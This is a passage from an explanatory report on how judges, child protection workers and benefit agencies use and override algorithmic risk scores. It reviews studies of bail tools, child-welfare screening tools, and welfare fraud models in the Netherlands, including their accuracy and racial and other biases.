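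Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on race and found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently. They too said that few of the studies were good, so their finding only weakly supports the claim that the tools are harmless. An average across courts can also hide changes in some courts, as Virginia's statewide figures may have done.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and they write that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too much on them. They point to frequent overrides and to the worksheet's declining influence in Virginia. But frequent overrides are poor evidence against overreliance, because judges can reject most of a tool's advice and still defer to it in many cases, as Kentucky's judges did.

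Their conclusion that the effects are modest describes Wisconsin well but Kentucky badly, and the recommendations may explain much of the difference. Kentucky's legislature recommended leniency in nine out of ten cases, while judges had been granting it in about three out of ten, so even judges who usually ignored the advice had many opportunities to follow it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the decisions the judge made without seeing the PSA already matched its recommendations in about two-thirds of cases, and where they differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher.

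## Do officials make better decisions when they override the score?

Overriding a score improves a decision only when the official knows something relevant that the tool leaves out, or interprets the recorded facts better than the tool weighs them. For example, a judge has good reason to disregard the points for a missed hearing if the defendant was in hospital that day, but a judge who jails a low-scoring man because he looks shifty may be adding only random error. Both count as overrides, so the override rate doesn't measure whether overrides help.

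### Testing an override

Judges override the score for two reasons. Some agree with the tool about who is riskiest but want to release more or fewer people than it recommends. Others disagree about who is riskiest. Only the second group claims to predict better than the tool, so a fair test of that claim has to control for how many people each judge releases.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in the working paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, test whether judges' overrides improve decisions by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or commit a new offence. The tool would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or committed a new offence, the judge's discretion added two cases of misconduct without changing the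 number of people in jail. A judge who released the 80 lowest scorers would tie with the tool, even if the local policy recommended releasing 90.

The judge jailed some of the people the tool would have released, so nobody can observe the figure of 12 directly (the selective labels problem). The researchers estimate it from other judges' cases. In the city they studied, judges rotate through shifts, so which judge hears a defendant arrested at a given time is close to random. Among defendants below a certain score, some judges release nearly everyone and others release fewer. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, then extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct would follow if everyone below that score went free. They repeat this for a range of scores.

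### Sixty-two judges in one city

The data cover 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large, unnamed city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The local tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of the cases. Judges usually decided from a written report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

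The judges responded to the recommendations. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. But 54% of the people the tool recommended detaining went free, and 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail.

Misconduct among the people these judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the tool alone would have produced at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They report the same shares in the published version (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025). The gap seems to reflect skill more than luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period helped predict performance in the second half.

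The working paper also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a plausible range of about 40% to 97%. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges released. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city could release everyone and have a lower misconduct rate.

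But that rate counts only released people. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of them got into trouble. Releasing all 100 would raise that number to nearly 15, so total misconduct would go up even though the rate went down. By the same arithmetic, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have got into trouble, a much lower share than among those the judges released.

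This implied figure depends heavily on the shape of the line the researchers fit. When they fit a curve instead of a straight line, their estimate for all defendants drops to 13.5%, which would mean that only about 2% of the detained people were going to commit misconduct, and that is hard to believe. The comparison with the tool depends less on this choice. When the researchers extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allow for the best and worst behaviour by everyone else, at least 87% of judges still do worse than the tool.

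The judges do not seem to have been pursuing some other goal. By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness.

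The study counts a defendant as detained if he could not pay cash bail, even if the judge expected him to pay. Judges who did worse than the tool set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often than the others, and had especially poor results when they did. Part of the 2.4-point gap may therefore arise because cash bail frees defendants who have money, rather than because judges misjudge who is dangerous.

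### What the better judges knew

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what distinguished the better ones. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that he or she did worse than the tool. This threshold is generous, so some high-skill judges probably did worse than the tool, though on average the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the tool's.

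The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the tool equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges made better decisions than the model imitating them, while the low-skill judges made worse decisions than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how the judges used information outside the score.

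Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, and more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor. Angelova and colleagues write that the telephone number and address predict misconduct poorly and that the other two factors do predict it, but they do not print the figures. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to race, when deciding whether to set cash bail.

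Low-skill judges also reacted to news that had little to do with the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then soon recovered. Usually, a different judge had released the person who was rearrested. Low-skill judges accounted for the drop, which was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

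Better prediction may not fully explain the high-skill judges' results. When they released people, they also ordered pretrial supervision about 13 percentage points more often than the low-skill judges did, and drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often. If those conditions helped people return to court, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from managing risk rather than recognising it.

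A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would have trouble choosing them, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this was the only clear difference among the eight characteristics the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance.

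### Overrides in New York City

In New York City, judges depart from the recommendations much more often. The city's assessment scores defendants from 0 to 25, with higher scores for people more likely to attend all their court dates. It recommends release on recognizance (release on a promise to return, with no other conditions), recommends against it, or advises the judge to consider all options. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

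| Charge | Cases in which the assessment recommended unconditional release | Judges granted it when recommended | Judges refused it when the assessment advised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges were much more likely to follow strict recommendations than lenient ones. When the assessment recommended unconditional release for someone charged with a violent felony, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time and ordered supervised release 29% of the time.

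These harsh overrides were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants. In violent felony cases with a recommendation of unconditional release, judges granted it to 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. The recommendations hardly differed by race. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors, the gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 to 9 percentage points. The remaining gap could reflect bias, but it could also reflect differences between cases that the data do not capture, since one charge category combined robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping.

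The report measures agreement and does not test whether the overrides improved decisions. It cites a validation study in which 92% of released people with a violent felony charge and a recommendation of unconditional release attended every court date. Many of the overrides were therefore probably unnecessary. But judges had chosen to release these people or had set bail they could pay, and some may have had supervision to help them return to court, so the detained defendants might have done somewhat worse.

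Judges and the tool disagreed partly about how high a score people needed for unconditional release. In violent felony cases, judges granted it to 39% of people with a perfect score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22, although all of them had the same recommendation. The judges' decisions roughly followed the tool's ranking, but with a far stricter cut-off.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges also give too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the score already includes. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they compare people with the same recommendation, not the same score. Someone with a 19 is less likely to return than someone with a 25, so a judge who treats them differently is not necessarily counting the same fact twice.

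### Were the judges pursuing other lawful aims?

New York judges may set bail or detain someone only to secure the defendant's return to court, not to protect public safety. When the assessment recommended unconditional release, judges granted it in 48% of assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapon cases. Earlier research that Goh and colleagues cite found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to attend court. Fear of what the defendant might do with a gun therefore explains the judges' caution better than flight risk does.

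The statute lists factors judges must consider, and since 2022 these have included a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. A judge could reasonably read this as an instruction to be careful with gun cases, even though the law still ties the final decision to court attendance. The assessment predicts only attendance, so it cannot show whether the judges were wrong about danger. Their overrides may have prevented some violence even if they were legally doubtful.

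Judges may also have feared public blame, as Esthappan found in other cities, but avoiding blame is not a lawful aim of bail.

Many judges may also not have looked at the assessment. Goh and colleagues warn that judges' agreement with it in misdemeanor cases could be a coincidence, and that a judge who never read the recommendation did not consciously reject it. *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), a brief by ideas42, which applies behavioural science to policy, found barriers to using the assessment in court and suggested that judges would use it more if the report were better designed.

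Differences between boroughs also suggest that local habits matter. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of recommendations for unconditional release in nonviolent felony cases, compared with about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. But Bronx judges granted unconditional release in half of the misdemeanor cases where the assessment advised against it. They probably followed lenient recommendations more because they were lenient themselves than because they trusted the tool.

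### What closer adherence might do

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study from the nonprofit research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely followed them, but their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more. RAND concludes that if the judges who rarely follow recommendations followed them more often, more people could go free with no effect on public safety.

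The equal reoffending rates in the two studies mean different things because they cover different people. The mid-Atlantic study measures misconduct only among released people, so three times as many releases at the same rate would mean three times as much misconduct. RAND compares everyone assigned to each group of judges, including people the judges detained, so equal rates there mean that the additional releases did not noticeably increase total reoffending.

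A forecast based on this comparison assumes that the two groups of judges faced similar defendants, or that the analysis corrected for the differences. This matters because Anwar and colleagues found that the area a judge represents helps to predict how often the judge follows the tool. The forecast also assumes that reluctant judges, if persuaded to follow the tool, would get the same results as judges who follow it willingly. The willing judges may be better at spotting the cases in which the tool is wrong. If so, a rule requiring all judges to follow the tool more often might work less well than the comparison suggests.

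### Overrides by pretrial, probation and prison staff

Pretrial officers in the mid-Atlantic city could also recommend overriding the score if a supervisor approved. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. According to Angelova and colleagues, the aggravating factors the officers noted, most often a perceived threat to the community, did predict misconduct, so their overrides could correct a score that was too low. But the officers rarely passed on reasons for leniency, such as a hospital stay that explained a missed hearing, and so could seldom correct a score that was too high.

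Overrides by probation officers are in one way easier to test. Moving someone from moderate to high risk usually means closer supervision in the community, so researchers can see whether the person reoffends. Suppose 20% of people with a moderate score reoffend, and 40% of those with a high score. If 38% of the people officers moved up reoffend, the officers noticed something the tool missed. If only 21% do, the overrides mostly put people under close supervision needlessly. The comparison can still mislead, because close supervision may prevent some offences and reveal others.

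In prisons, the same test would have to account for the effects of security levels and programs. A counsellor who overrides COMPAS may be right about the risk, but the prisoner's later behaviour will also depend on the rehabilitation program the counsellor chose.

Any such test also assumes that the software computes the score correctly. When Dutch probation officers departed from OXREC's faulty results, they may have corrected some errors and replaced some correct categories with wrong ones. Officials who can override a score can at least reject one that was miscalculated, but a study of a tool that works as designed would not measure this benefit.

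## How do child protection workers use risk scores?

When someone phones a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, child protection workers have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. US agencies receive about four million of these calls a year and cannot visit every family. Workers who decide wrongly may put a family through a needless, intrusive inquiry or leave a child in danger.

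People who call a child welfare hotline often give too little information for workers to decide whether to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) explains that workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the hotline takes about 15,000 calls a year, can therefore look up a family's criminal history and use of public assistance. The county's records contain hundreds of items per case, and a risk score condenses them into one number. By 2021, 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

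### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The tool that Grimon and Mills (2026) tested in *Better Together?* scores each child from 1 to 20 on the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. So although 15 is high on the scale, about six in seven children who get that score are not placed in that time.

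The tool's developers, at the Centre for Social Data Analytics, trained it on about 500,000 past reports about children in Colorado. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. The tool does not use race or the caller's current allegation. A child with no such history can therefore get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

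The developers chose removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's files. But a removal, like an arrest, is an official action over which workers have some discretion. If they remove poor children more readily than rich children in equal danger, the tool will rate poor children as riskier. Undiscovered abuse does not count. Grimon and Mills calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that nobody investigated.

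Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than the agency's habits. Among children whose scores the workers could not see, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This held across racial, gender and income groups. Still, a high risk of harm does not necessarily mean that an investigation would do much good. If an investigator visited a high-scoring family last month, another visit may achieve little.

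### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran their trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, they randomized whether a team could see a family's scores, and a family kept its assignment if it was reported again. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

Workers did not have to consult the tool, though managers encouraged them to. Their notes include a score for 73% of the children whose scores were available. Actual use was probably higher, since some teams may have looked at a score without writing it down.

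Grimon and Mills measured success with hospital records from the whole state, counting visits starting 30 days after the report. The agency's own records would have been a poor measure, because seeing a score could change what the agency did and therefore what it recorded. The figures below are calculated from the study's estimates, and one visit can fall into several categories.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Score unavailable | Score available | *p*-value |
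|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority | 543 | 474 | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | 132 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency | 137 | 121 | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | 45 | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 15 | 10 | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | 10 | 0.585 |

The paper's most prominent figure is a 21% fall in injury visits, with a plausible range of about 2% to 39%. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of a *p*-value below 0.05. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

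All six kinds of visit fell, so Grimon and Mills also combined them into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them, and four other methods gave *p*-values between 0.045 and 0.100. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, which is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.004), but they had not planned that test in advance. These results are fairly good evidence that the tool reduced harm, but weak evidence of how much.

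The trial's random assignment was also flawed. The developers' centre, which ran the software, accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. An attempt to fix the error moved another 80 children from the control group into the group with scores. If those 80 would otherwise have had no harmful visits, the drop in the index shrinks to 0.04 and could more easily be due to chance.

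The centre also supplied the scores and the record of who was in which group. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, helps lead the research program that the study belongs to. Grimon and Mills say they are independent of the developers, and a Princeton research centre funded their project. The hospital records came from outside both the agency and the developers' centre, which makes the main result harder to attribute to the study's ties to the developers. A replication by a team without such ties would still be valuable.

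### Better decisions without following the score

Workers investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the scores, and seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. A researcher who measured only how often workers agreed with the tool would have concluded that it had no effect.

Workers seem to have changed which children they investigated. Suppose 10 of 100 reported children would be seriously hurt if no one visited, and a visit prevents half of these injuries. A team that visits 30 children, including 3 of the 10, prevents 1.5 injuries on average. If its 30 visits include 5 of the 10, it prevents 2.5, and the number of unvisited children who are hurt falls from 7 to 5.

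Grimon and Mills found both signs of this pattern. Among children whom workers decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when the team had seen a score, though the difference was only borderline significant. Among those they did investigate, the agency discovered an injury in about 11% when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. The investigators did not normally see the score, so it probably did not prompt them to look harder.

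A score could help even if no one follows it, and the teams' notes offer some evidence of how. When scores were available, the share of notes mentioning siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share using words about timing, such as "prior" or "new", rose from 65% to 69%. The health benefits appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what the new allegation added.

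The score, whether high or low, might have worked only as a reminder to consider the family's past. A further trial could test this by giving some teams a written reminder and others a score.

The researchers also simulated a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than workers who could see the scores, unless an investigation prevents an implausibly large amount of harm. It would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. The comparison may not apply elsewhere, since this county is whiter and richer than the country, and a worker deciding alone may use a score differently from a team.

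### Black children in the trial

When workers did not have the scores, they investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children with below-median scores, at 43 percentage points in the main regression. (The paper's text gives 60, which does not match its table.) The gap almost disappeared when workers had the scores. Low scores may have led workers to reconsider assumptions about Black families that they would not have made about white families.

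However, only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills urge more caution about these results than about the rest. The change is not statistically significant in the version of the test they registered in advance, nor when they add hospital records to the agency's data on race.

The evidence on health inequality is no stronger. The estimates suggest that harm decreased most among Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of the reductions in inequality is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

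### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The original version scored each child's risk of being removed from home and of being the subject of another hotline call. Workers saw the highest of these scores among all the children in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, though workers could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

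The county later discovered that its software had been calculating some scores from wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zero when a family did have a record. This was a rare chance to see what workers do with a miscalculated score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen with corrected ones for 11,802 reports.

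When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and treated these cases differently only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

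The social workers who visited the families tended to agree with these choices. When a score of 11 to 15 was too low, they opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15% of other families with scores in that range.

The workers could have produced much the same pattern without suspecting that any score was wrong, by reading the files and ignoring the scores. They still had the original records, with the correct family history, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired after the tool arrived may be less able to judge cases without it.

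The tool seems to have influenced decisions. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58% to 71% among cases that the correct calculation would mark as mandatory. Workers investigated these cases about equally often whatever score the screen showed, so the displayed score cannot fully explain the rise. Perhaps introducing the tool changed how workers read the records.

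### Who narrowed the racial gap?

A team at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers had reduced racial disparities in the tool's output. The county then told the researchers that they had used unsuitable data, in which some children had more than one identification number. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with new data from the county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. These are the corrected investigation rates for cases in which workers had a choice:

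| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still holds, but it comes from comparing the workers' decisions with a rule that the county never used. Under that rule, the county would have investigated every child with a high score, far more children of both races than the workers chose. The workers prevented the much wider racial gap that the rule would have produced, but the actual gap hardly changed after the county introduced the tool.

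The correction also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it. In the original analysis, the tool was 51.0% accurate and the workers 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was 48.4% accurate and the workers 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think either can be called more accurate. Accuracy is also hard to measure because a decision to investigate can itself lead to the removal that the tool predicts.

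Grimon and Mills cite two evaluations, from 2019 and 2024, which found that racial disparities narrowed after Allegheny County introduced the tool. The county commissioned the first, and two of the three people who wrote the second had helped develop the tool. Both essentially compare the periods before and after the county introduced it, so other changes in the county could account for some of the narrowing.

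The tool gave workers little help in judging whether a score was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it showed only the number, with no explanation or list of the facts behind it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* argues that the tool has made screening more complicated and left workers to correct its biases. The approval rule put some pressure on workers to agree with the score, since declining a "mandatory" case took an extra step and a supervisor's consent. Even so, they declined about a third of those cases.

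### Objections from families and critics

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that these tools oversample the poor. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes this criticism. Allegheny's tool draws on records of public welfare and behavioural health services. A parent who gets help from the county appears in those records, but a parent who pays a private therapist may not, even if their children are equally safe.

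De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases with the highest corrected scores, investigation rates did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. This suggests that workers did not override the tool more readily for better-off families. Eubanks's complaint is about who gets a high score in the first place, which this finding does not address. In the Colorado simulation, following the scores alone would have sent investigators to more low-income families, which supports her complaint. The simulation also suggests that workers can offset the problem if they are free to depart from the score.

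*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) describes research in which families and others affected by child welfare agencies worried that the tools perpetuate bias, miss the context of a family's life and could distort workers' decisions. They also objected that outsiders could not see how the tools calculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that some of this unease came from distrust of the child welfare system itself, which a better algorithm would not remove.

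Some tools have had the more basic problem of inaccurate predictions. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), from a group that publishes critical investigations of child welfare agencies, reports that an Illinois system gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury. The system missed children whose deaths later made the news, and the state ended the program in December 2017. In Los Angeles, an early pilot correctly identified 171 cases at the highest risk but raised 3,829 false alarms. With about 96% of alerts false, workers could hardly use them to decide whom to visit first. The county dropped that tool and later adopted a different one after reporting that a pilot had improved child safety.

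### Oregon's withdrawal and Allegheny's present position

Oregon dropped its Safety at Screening Tool in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation into racial disparities in this kind of scoring. Grimon and Mills cite the decision as an example of states holding back because of concerns about bias. The decision doesn't show whether Oregon's workers had made better or worse decisions with the tool.

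A federal inquiry into whether Allegheny's tool discriminates against disabled people began in 2022. The tool uses behavioural health records, which naturally raises that question. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the inquiry was still open and had produced no public findings. The article comes from the same critical group, which has since revised it for accuracy, so the inquiry's status needs confirmation from an official source. The Colorado tool leaves out disability but still ranks children well enough to be useful, with an AUC of 0.76.

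According to PMC Intelligence Desk, a $6 million federal program will also pay for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics, including for decisions at the hotline, with the first awards due around September 30, 2026.

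## What happens when benefit agencies score claimants?

A benefit agency can score all its claimants, including people nobody has complained about, and pick some of them for investigation. Child protection workers, by contrast, screen families whom someone has reported.

A bail score directly affects whether a defendant goes to jail, but a benefit agency uses a fraud score only to choose which claims to examine more closely. Coercion comes later, when an investigator visits the claimant's home or the agency stops payments or demands money back. Unlike a bail judge, the investigator can check whether the score was right before acting on it. Wrongly flagging a claimant should therefore do limited harm, as long as the investigator keeps an open mind and the agency keeps paying during the investigation.

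Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS automated the finding that someone owed money or had committed fraud, rather than mainly ranking people by risk. Robodebt sent incorrect debts to people who were already struggling, according to Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights*.

### Why most flagged claimants can be innocent

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and that a model catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

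| | Committed fraud | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 980 | 1,120 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,820 | 8,880 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only one in eight of the flagged claimants committed fraud. The model is still useful to an agency that can investigate just 1,120 people, because it finds 140 fraudsters, six times the roughly 22 that a random selection of that size would include. Predictions of violent arrest before trial also beat chance, even though most of the flags are wrong.

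The outcome for the 980 innocent people depends on the investigators. If they recognise all 140 fraudsters but wrongly find fraud in 5% of the innocent cases, they make 49 false findings, about a quarter of all their findings of fraud. If the flag makes them more suspicious and that error rate rises to 20%, they make 196 false findings, and most of the people they accuse are innocent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

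The Dutch government pays up to 96% of a low-income family's childcare costs. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing money without having done anything wrong. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies largely on reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary inquiry, describes how the model worked.

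The developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application on several dozen risk factors. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for review. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept because citizenship affected the score.

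The civil servant who reviewed an application was not told why it had scored highly, so they could not check whatever fact had raised the score. By then the family's payments had already stopped, because the tax authorities suspended them as soon as the model selected someone.

Reviewers could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. The authorities could reclaim everything they had paid and refuse any future benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share. The bill could easily reach tens of thousands of euros, and poorer families often owed more because they had received more. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, which barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.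 The tax authorities were expected to recover enough to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

The cabinet resigned in January 2021. By June, the government had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused, and 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

It is unclear how much of this harm the model caused. Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the model, and officials also searched for suspects by nationality themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The rule about missing signatures would have ruined a family even if the authorities had picked it at random, but the model made some families, especially those without Dutch citizenship, more likely to face that rule.

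The Dutch government had another system, SyRI, for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court held that the legislation behind it violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the plaintiffs.

Fraud scoring continued in the Netherlands after the judgment. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority, in its annual report for 2023, found that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a commission called for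 a halt to data-driven fraud profiling.

### Rotterdam's ranked list

Rotterdam gave journalists the actual model it used to score welfare recipients, which almost no other agency has done. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients by a score between 0 and 1 and selected about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people for investigation in an average year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The model added up the results of 500 small decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

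Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. If 2% of recipients were breaking the rules, 1,000 people picked at random would include 20 rule-breakers, and 1,000 picked by the model would include 30, on one reading of the 50% figure. The other 970 would be investigated despite following the rules. The earlier example was generous in assuming a model six times better than chance.

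To find out what affected the scores, the journalists ran the model on two copies of the training data, identical except that everyone in one was a man and everyone in the other a woman. They tested other characteristics the same way. Being a woman, a parent, young, short of money or poor at Dutch raised a person's score. The test shows that the city treated people as more suspect for things they could not change. It does not show whether women with high scores broke the rules less often than men with the same scores, because Lighthouse Reports had no data on how often the model was right about each group.

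When Rotterdam's model flagged a claimant, city staff investigated. Sometimes they only checked documents. In other cases they visited people's homes, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. The "fraud" cases used to train the model also included unintentional mistakes.

Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city suspended the model in 2021. Outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results, WIRED reports. The city accepted all the recommendations in its audit office's report on algorithms, according to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*.

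### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that screened new welfare applications. It used 15 facts about applicants, excluding gender, nationality and ethnicity. Its developers chose a method that let staff see how each fact affected the score. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and to be right about a larger share of them.

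The first version was biased anyway, at least by the measure the city had chosen. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
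| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, whether the score was fair depends on the measure. Flags were more often correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, but non-Dutch applicants were also more likely to be investigated needlessly. The city chose to equalise the rate of needless investigations across groups, because it cared most about how that burden was shared.

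The city did this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

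The city then used the model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely to uncover a problem than before. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

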